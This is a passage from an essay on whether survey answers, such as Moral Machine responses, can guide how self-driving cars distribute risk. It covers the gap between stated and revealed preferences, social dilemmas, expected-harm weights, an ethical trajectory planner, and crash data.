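Forster and Neugebauer then looked separately at respondents who were less inclined to give answers that made them look good, and at those who took more time. Neither group's answers came closer to employers' real behaviour. The mismatch also remained when they compared only employers who had taken part in both halves of the experiment.

Swiss respondents showed a prejudice in their survey answers that German employers did not, perhaps because Swiss politicians had argued openly about naturalisation for years. Some employers may also pass over applicants with Turkish names without meaning to, in which case honest answers about their intentions would not reveal it. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right, but they show that a match in one setting is weak evidence of a match in another, even when both surveys ask about the same kind of prejudice.

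### Cars that people praise but would not buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found the best-known mismatch about self-driving cars in six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. They ran the surveys in 2015 and published the results in 2016. Participants considered a car that must either kill pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints the paper with explanatory notes.

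In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian. In the third, participants imagined a family member beside them in the car, and on average they still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not.

With a family member on board, however, participants' median likelihood of buying a car that minimises deaths was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protects its passengers at all costs. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. The program that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for use in the participant's own.

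The study compares what people say when judging as citizens with what they say when imagining themselves as customers. Both are stated preferences, since nobody in these surveys bought anything. The results are therefore evidence that answers change with the respondent's role, but not direct evidence that people's purchases contradict their answers.

It also does not have to mean that anyone was inconsistent. Imagine a country of a million people who each own a car and also walk. Ten times a year, a car carrying its owner heads for ten pedestrians and can save them only by killing the owner. If every car minimises deaths, ten owners die each year. If every car protects its passengers, 100 pedestrians die. The table shows one person's annual risk of death, in chances per million.

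| | Everyone else's car minimises deaths | Everyone else's car protects its passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's car minimises deaths | 10 | 110 |
| Owner's car protects its passengers | 0 | 100 |

A protective car lowers its owner's risk by ten in a million, whatever everyone else does. But if all owners choose protective cars, each faces a risk of 100 in a million instead of 10. This is a *social dilemma*, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if they all do. An owner can consistently want other people to have cars that minimise deaths, think such cars are morally better, and still prefer not to buy one.

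The usual remedy for a social dilemma is a law that binds everyone, which in this example would cut each owner's risk from 100 to 10. But participants disliked that idea too. In the fifth survey, average support for a law requiring cars to sacrifice a passenger was below the midpoint of the scale, even if the sacrifice would save ten people. In the sixth, the median likelihood of considering buying a car was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with it.

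The risks in the table cannot explain this opposition. Some participants may have distrusted the government with such a power, or expected to spend far more time in cars than on foot. Either would be a coherent reason to object. Others may have hoped that everyone else would buy the self-sacrificing car voluntarily, which cannot work if most people hope the same. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan warn that the answers came at the very beginning of a public debate and might not last.

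### The conditions applied to a Moral Machine question

How well a Moral Machine answer meets the six conditions depends on the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

| Condition | Predicting a vote on a rule for cars | Predicting what someone would buy or how they would steer |
|---|---|---|
| The question matches the choice | Partly: a ballot would cover a general rule, not one scene with certain deaths | No: users saw no prices and drove no car |
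| The role is the same | Yes: users and voters both judge what cars should do | No: users were judging a car's decision, not buying or driving one |
| The answer seems to matter | Doubtful: users were playing a game that controlled no car | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Honesty is the best reply | Yes, if a majority vote settles each dilemma separately; not if the answers feed an average | Users had nothing to gain by lying |
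| The choice is familiar | No | Partly for buying a car; no for choosing whom to hit |
| No answer is flattering | Mostly: users were willing to favour executives over homeless people | Doubtful: people may not want to admit that they would put themselves first |

The answers are therefore better evidence of how people would vote than of what they would buy or do at the wheel. Even as evidence of votes they are limited, because the choice was unfamiliar and respondents probably did not think their answers mattered. Unfamiliarity may also explain some of the unstable answers researchers have found in moral surveys.

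A city could improve on this by telling a representative sample of residents that the council will consider their answers before it licenses driverless taxis, then asking them to accept or reject one specific rule. This would meet most of the conditions, but the choice would still be unfamiliar, and each answer would give the council very little information.

### Which behaviour should count

Anyone who wants survey answers to match behaviour has to decide which behaviour they should match. For a self-driving car's rule, the main candidates are what drivers do in emergencies, what customers buy, how citizens vote, and what people put up with.

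An economist who infers a preference from a choice assumes that the person saw the options and picked one. This is reasonable in a shop, but a driver whose brakes fail may not notice a second group of pedestrians. Staying on course would then reveal nothing about whom the driver wanted to save.

Even a deliberate choice in an emergency is hard to interpret, because people who do nothing can have different reasons, as the shock experiments showed. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) uses four versions of each dilemma to separate obedience to a moral norm from a preference for not acting. Acting does more good than harm in two versions and more harm than good in the other two. Within each pair, a moral norm forbids acting in one version and requires it in the other. People who choose inaction in all four versions are following neither the consequences nor the norm. A survey can present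 all four versions to the same person, but a driver faces only one. When people retook such a test a month later, their sensitivity to consequences and to norms was fairly stable (correlations of 0.81 and 0.84), but their preference for inaction was much less so (0.41), partly because the test measures it less precisely.

Purchases are easier to interpret, and they deserve some weight because customers accept the risk to themselves. But pedestrians have no say in which cars people buy. In the example of the million owners, the market would produce the outcome with 100 deaths, which every owner thinks is worse than the outcome with ten. A manufacturer could use sales to tell which cars will succeed, but not as evidence that the public had chosen those deaths.

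Tolerance is the weakest of the four. If a city's residents don't protest against the rule its driverless taxis follow, they may approve of it, but they may equally not know what it is, because the taxis will almost never have to apply it.

Voting fits the purpose best, because it puts people in the position of deciding for everybody and gives the pedestrian the same say as the owner. Unlike a purchase, however, a single vote almost never changes the result, so voters can support a demanding rule without expecting to make the sacrifices it requires. A real vote can also be unjust. In the Swiss secret ballots, voters discriminated by origin even though the country's constitution prohibits it. Hainmueller and colleagues' best survey predicted this accurately, but that did not justify the rejections.

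Some people would still give a split-second reaction more authority than any considered answer. It is easy to say that one would die to save ten strangers, and people can talk themselves into principles they could never live by. A father who swerves without thinking to protect his daughter shows something about what matters to him. Fast reactions can also draw on years of practice, as an experienced driver's often do.

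Carson and Groves note that people often put much less time and effort into decisions in real markets than into answering a survey. They think the more careful survey answers are better for policy, even when they differ from what people actually buy. Their argument is about purchases, but it seems stronger for emergencies, where a driver has less time to decide than a shopper does.

The German employers are a good test of the two views because they treated Turkish and German names alike in the survey but not in practice. If behaviour always had more authority than considered answers, a company automating its hiring should program the seven-point penalty into its software. Hardly anyone would accept that, and presumably many of the employers would object too.

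Behaviour is a better guide when the question is how much a rule can demand of people. If parents will not ride in a car that might sacrifice their children, a regulator should take that seriously, no matter how many of them called the sacrifice moral in a survey. Their refusal is evidence of what people can accept for their own families, but not evidence that a stranger's child on the crossing deserves less protection.

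## Whether a ranking can guide decisions under uncertainty

Even if everyone accepted and acted on a survey's ranking, a car might be unable to follow it. Moral Machine users knew exactly who would die under each option, but a real car has only estimates. Its cameras may not show whether the figure ahead is a child or a small adult, and its software cannot predict with certainty whether a swerve will work or a collision will kill anyone.

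### The missing number

The article in The Conversation raises the question of how a car should weigh a 10% probability of killing a child against a 50% probability of killing a pensioner. Most people would spare the child if one of the two had to die, but here protecting the child means exposing the pensioner to a risk five times as large.

Let the child's death count *k* times as much as the pensioner's. If the car should minimise expected harm (the probability of each death multiplied by how much it counts), it should endanger the pensioner only when

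0.1 × k > 0.5, which means k > 5

A ranking that puts saving the child first shows that people consider the child's death worse than the pensioner's, but not how much worse. Someone who thinks it is twice as bad and someone who thinks it is ten times as bad would give the same ranking. But suppose a car must choose between a 10% risk of killing the child and a 50% risk of killing the pensioner. If they weigh each risk by how bad the death would be, the first person would have the car risk the child (0.2 against 0.5), and the second would have it risk the pensioner (1.0 against 0.5).

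The ranking is enough to decide when the child's risk is at least as large as the pensioner's, because the ranking favours the child and the pensioner is at no greater risk. If each risk were equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100%, independently of the other, this would be true in half of all cases, and the car would need a value for *k* in the other half.

Doubt about who is in the road can also reverse the decision. Suppose a child's death counts seven times as much as the pensioner's, and a younger adult's counts twice as much. If the figure ahead is a child, the expected harm is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, and the car should protect the child. If the figure is equally likely to be a child or a small adult, the expected harm falls to 0.1 × (0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.45, and the car should protect the pensioner. Such doubts are common. The review *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026)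 identifies errors in perception and classification as the main way deployed systems fail.

Some people also reject minimising expected harm as a rule for cars. In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) points out that principles for cases where the outcomes are certain may not extend to risky ones. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill one person to save five must still decide whether it is wrong to expose one person to a 1% risk of death to save five. Forbidding all risk would rule out driving, but allowing some requires a threshold, which the original case does not supply. Himmelreich cites the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who concludes that none of the principles drawn from trolley problems can handle ordinary risk.

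### Why a 90% majority does not mean nine to one

The size of a majority can't supply the missing number, because it shows how many people favour the young person, not how strongly they do. If 90% of people would spare the young person over an old one, the formula behind Freedman and colleagues' kidney weights would count a young life nine times as much as an old one, because 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* criticises the kidney system for treating such weights as measures of social value.

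The share of people who prefer an outcome doesn't measure how much better they think it is. Suppose 95% of people would rather a car spared six strangers than five. If the 95-to-5 split measured relative value, six lives would be worth 19 times as much as five. To anyone who counts lives equally, they are worth 1.2 times as much, and the majority is large only because the choice is easy.

In the example of the child and the pensioner, this mistake could change whom the car protects, even though the size of a majority doesn't measure how much risk anybody would accept. A 90% majority would give *k* = 9, so the car would protect the child. The Moral Machine's figure of about 74.5% for sparing the young would give *k* = 2.9, so the car would protect the pensioner.

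The averaged scores that Noothigattu and colleagues proposed for cars reflect how consistently people choose between certain deaths, so they do not show how much extra risk to one person voters would accept to protect another. If a voter always saves the child over the pensioner, that voter's scores for the two will differ widely, whether the voter would double the pensioner's risk to protect the child or multiply it by 20.

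### Whether the dilemmas are too artificial

Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that these dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use and should not inform engineering or policy. Some researchers who run experiments with them partly agree. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* acknowledges that the dilemmas largely exaggerate the decisions cars will face, and recommends studying more likely ones, such as how aggressively a car should overtake.

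Himmelreich objects that trolley cases may rarely occur, because they require a car that cannot avoid a crash but can still control whom it hits. If the whole system fails, the car has no such control. If the car works and a pedestrian suddenly appears, there may be time to steer at low speed, but hitting a wall would probably only injure the passenger. At a speed that would kill the passenger, there may be no time to steer.

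He presents this as a worry because it depends on engineering facts he cannot settle, and he accepts that brakes and steering can fail separately. The argument is also weaker when both potential victims are pedestrians, because a moderate speed could kill either of them and still leave the car time to steer.

Himmelreich rejects the simpler objection that the cases are too rare to matter, because with enough driving they will happen. The Freewheeling blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. One case per 12 billion miles would still mean about 1,000 a year.

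In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, De Freitas and colleagues propose testing whether cars show common sense in ordinary traffic. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles, they want driving to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. These are good aims, but someone still has to decide how much risk a car may reasonably impose on one road user to protect another.

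### Small risks over many journeys

Defenders of the dilemmas reply that a car also distributes harm when it drives normally. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan argue that a car designed only to avoid crashes has no basis for choosing between paths that are all likely to cause casualties. They also describe "statistical trolleys". Krügel and Uhl (2024) explain this idea in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*: if a traffic situation occurs millions of times, some crashes become unavoidable in total, even when each journey is very safe.

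*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a rate of about 18 million a year. Suppose that each ride passes one cyclist, and that driving ten centimetres closer to the cyclist raises the chance of a collision by one in ten million. No passenger would notice the difference, but the taxis would hit about two more cyclists a year.

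Himmelreich, who called extreme situations "a distraction" in an article for general readers, agrees that these everyday choices matter, because every car with the same software approaches a crossing in the same way. Braking harder protects pedestrians but slows traffic, so a manufacturer has to balance pedestrian safety against traffic flow.

Ignoring the ethics of these choices can produce a hidden ranking. Himmelreich cites evidence that human drivers' willingness to yield varies with pedestrians' age and race, so a car that learned from those drivers could copy the pattern. American courts award more for the death of a high earner, which gives a manufacturer trying to limit its liability an incentive to make cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. Such cars would favour richer people, as Moral Machine users favoured executives, without needing to identify anyone's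 status.

Designers have to decide who bears more risk. But a ranking of outcomes in which people are certain to die does little to help them choose between options with slightly different probabilities of death.

### A planner that distributes risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that makes these decisions explicit. The software generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on each path by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate uses speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It ignores age and sex, which German law also excludes when danger to life is unavoidable.

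The software rejects paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no acceptable path exists. It then picks the path with the lowest cost, counting risk, travel time and comfort. When no path is acceptable, it counts only risk. The cost of risk is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where the *w*s are weights and the other terms are:

- *J_B*, the average risk to everyone the car has detected.
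- *J_E*, the average difference in risk between any two of them.
- *J_M*, the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to an adjustable power.
- *J_R*, a reduction for risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule. The reduction never removes a person's risk from the calculation entirely.

Suppose a car can take either of two paths past a cyclist. The greatest possible harm is the same on both, and nobody is responsible for the danger.

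| | Path 1 | Path 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to passenger | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Risk to cyclist | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Average risk (J_B) | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| Difference in risk (J_E) | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.070 | 0.045 |

With equal weights, the car takes the second path because that path spreads the risk more evenly, even though the total risk is higher. The car would take the first path if the weight on equality were less than a sixth of the weight on average risk, but a ranking of victims cannot determine how much weight to give equality.

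Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner, using equal weights, with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside the car faced much lower risk under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar.

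The simulated accidents were less conclusive. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, but there were few accidents to compare. Geisslinger and colleagues also left the responsibility term out of the test because the simulated road users did not react to the car. This term is the closest to the public's preference for lawful pedestrians and the most likely to cause disputes. They acknowledge that the software could not easily tell a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

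*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) examines whether the same manoeuvre looks equally risky to everyone. Its planner can minimise risk from any road user's perspective, and the results generally differ from those it gets using the car's perspective. Reducing the risk estimated by the car can increase the risk from someone else's perspective. A fair formula may therefore produce an unfair result if all the estimates come from the car.

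### Crash records and safety standards

Driverless taxis appear to crash much less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but that the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

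Waymo reports that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, with larger improvements for pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). It puts the reduction at 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026), which implies that about 185 injury crashes still happened. For serious crashes, it reports a 95% reduction (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

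None of these figures measures how often a car had to choose between victims. Even if Waymo's cars never faced such a choice, 271 million miles would be too few to show that these choices are negligible. If one case occurred every 12 billion miles, the fleet would have had only about a 2% chance of encountering one. By the usual 95% standard, zero cases in 271 million miles would also be compatible with a rate as high as one per 90 million miles. If all driving were similar, that would be over 130,000 cases a year worldwide. Regulators could learn more by requiring companies to report each time a car's software found no path with an acceptable risk, even if no crash followed.

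Safety rules also mostly leave open how to choose between victims. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examined the UN, EU, German and British rules for approving automated vehicles. The UN and EU rules require the absence of "unreasonable" risk, mostly meaning risk to life and limb. The German regulation is ambiguous because it assumes no risk at all in some places and no unreasonable risk in others. The British act is the most consistent but is general. A limit on unreasonable risk can keep a dangerous car off the road, but it does not determine how an approved car should divide the remaining risk between a passenger and a cyclist.

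The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested at Stanford CIS (2015) that any ethical choice made in advance could fail because of uncertainty, and that general rules such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in lane would be more practical. These rules do not need a ranking of victims, but they can conflict, as when a car can avoid a person only by leaving its lane. Manufacturers must then decide which rule has priority, or how much each one counts, and they have considerable freedom in doing so. Krügel and Uhl cite a 2014 patent on positioning a car within its lane as an example of manufacturers making judgments about risk, and think such judgments need public debate.

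### What to ask the public instead

A planner that distributes risk requires specific amounts, such as how much extra risk passengers should accept to make cyclists safer, how much total safety is worth giving up to share danger more equally, and how much slower traffic should be to prevent one more death.

Krügel and Uhl came closer to such questions in a survey of Germans. Participants saw a self-driving car between two other vehicles and moved it left or right in 99 steps. A collision was least likely in the middle, and moving towards either vehicle made a collision with it more likely. Any collision would kill everyone involved.

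On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, accepting a higher chance of a crash to make the worst crash less likely. The shift was modest, estimated at about nine steps when the passenger counts changed from one on each side to five against one. They also gave cyclists slightly more room than they gave a car with one passenger.

People who imagined themselves inside the self-driving car answered much as outside observers did. In Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's earlier surveys, by contrast, people preferred to buy cars that protected them. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more altruistic when they have a good chance of surviving. That is plausible, but the survey described the risk as very small and nobody faced it, so altruistic answers required little sacrifice.

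Of the 4,104 people who started the survey, only 1,807 answered both comprehension questions correctly and took part. Excluding the others made the answers more meaningful, but it also means the final sample may not represent the public. Participants saw the risks as red bars, so their answers do not directly give an exchange rate between collisions and lives.

*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with almost 11,000 participants in eight countries. The vast majority did not simply minimise the probability of an accident, and preferences were strikingly similar across cultures. Agreement about risk may therefore be easier to reach than the Moral Machine's differences between countries suggest.

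de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, gave people explicit probabilities. Participants programmed a car either to hit a wall, endangering themselves as the driver, or to continue towards five pedestrians. In the first experiment, 94 people faced cases in which the driver and the pedestrians had the same risk of serious injury or death, from 10% to 90%. Participants were less willing to hit the wall as the risk rose. Someone minimising expected harm would make the same choice at every level, because five people are always at risk on one side and one on the other. This is direct evidence that a choice between certain deaths may not predict a choice between smaller risks.

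In another experiment by de Melo and colleagues, 111 people could set the level of pedestrian risk above which the car should hit the wall. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but stayed below it, so participants gave the pedestrians' safety considerable weight. To calculate the average, the researchers counted "always hit the wall" as a threshold of zero and "always hit the pedestrians" as 100. The average therefore combines answers from people who were weighing risks with answers from people who may have been following a fixed rule.

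A survey could avoid asking about tiny probabilities by describing each rule's effects over a year. Suppose rule A leads to the deaths of 10 children and 100 pensioners, and rule B to the deaths of 20 children and 60 pensioners. Someone who minimises expected harm will prefer A only if they count a child's death as more than four times as bad as a pensioner's. Varying the numbers would narrow down this ratio, *k*, for each person, and people who think age should not matter could choose whichever rule causes fewer deaths. The same method would work for passengers and cyclists, and those answers would be easier to use because they do not depend on anyone's age.

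Researchers would still have to choose carefully how to combine the answers. Suppose half the public thinks a child's death counts twice as much as a pensioner's, and half thinks it counts ten times as much. The average is 6, so the car facing the 10% and 50% risks should protect the child. But if researchers ask how much a pensioner's death counts compared with a child's, the same people answer one-half and one-tenth. The average is 0.3, so a child's death counts only 3.3 times as much and the car should protect the pensioner. With an odd number of respondents, the median gives the same result whichever way researchers ask the question. If people want to minimise expected harm, the median also matches what a majority would choose at every level of risk.
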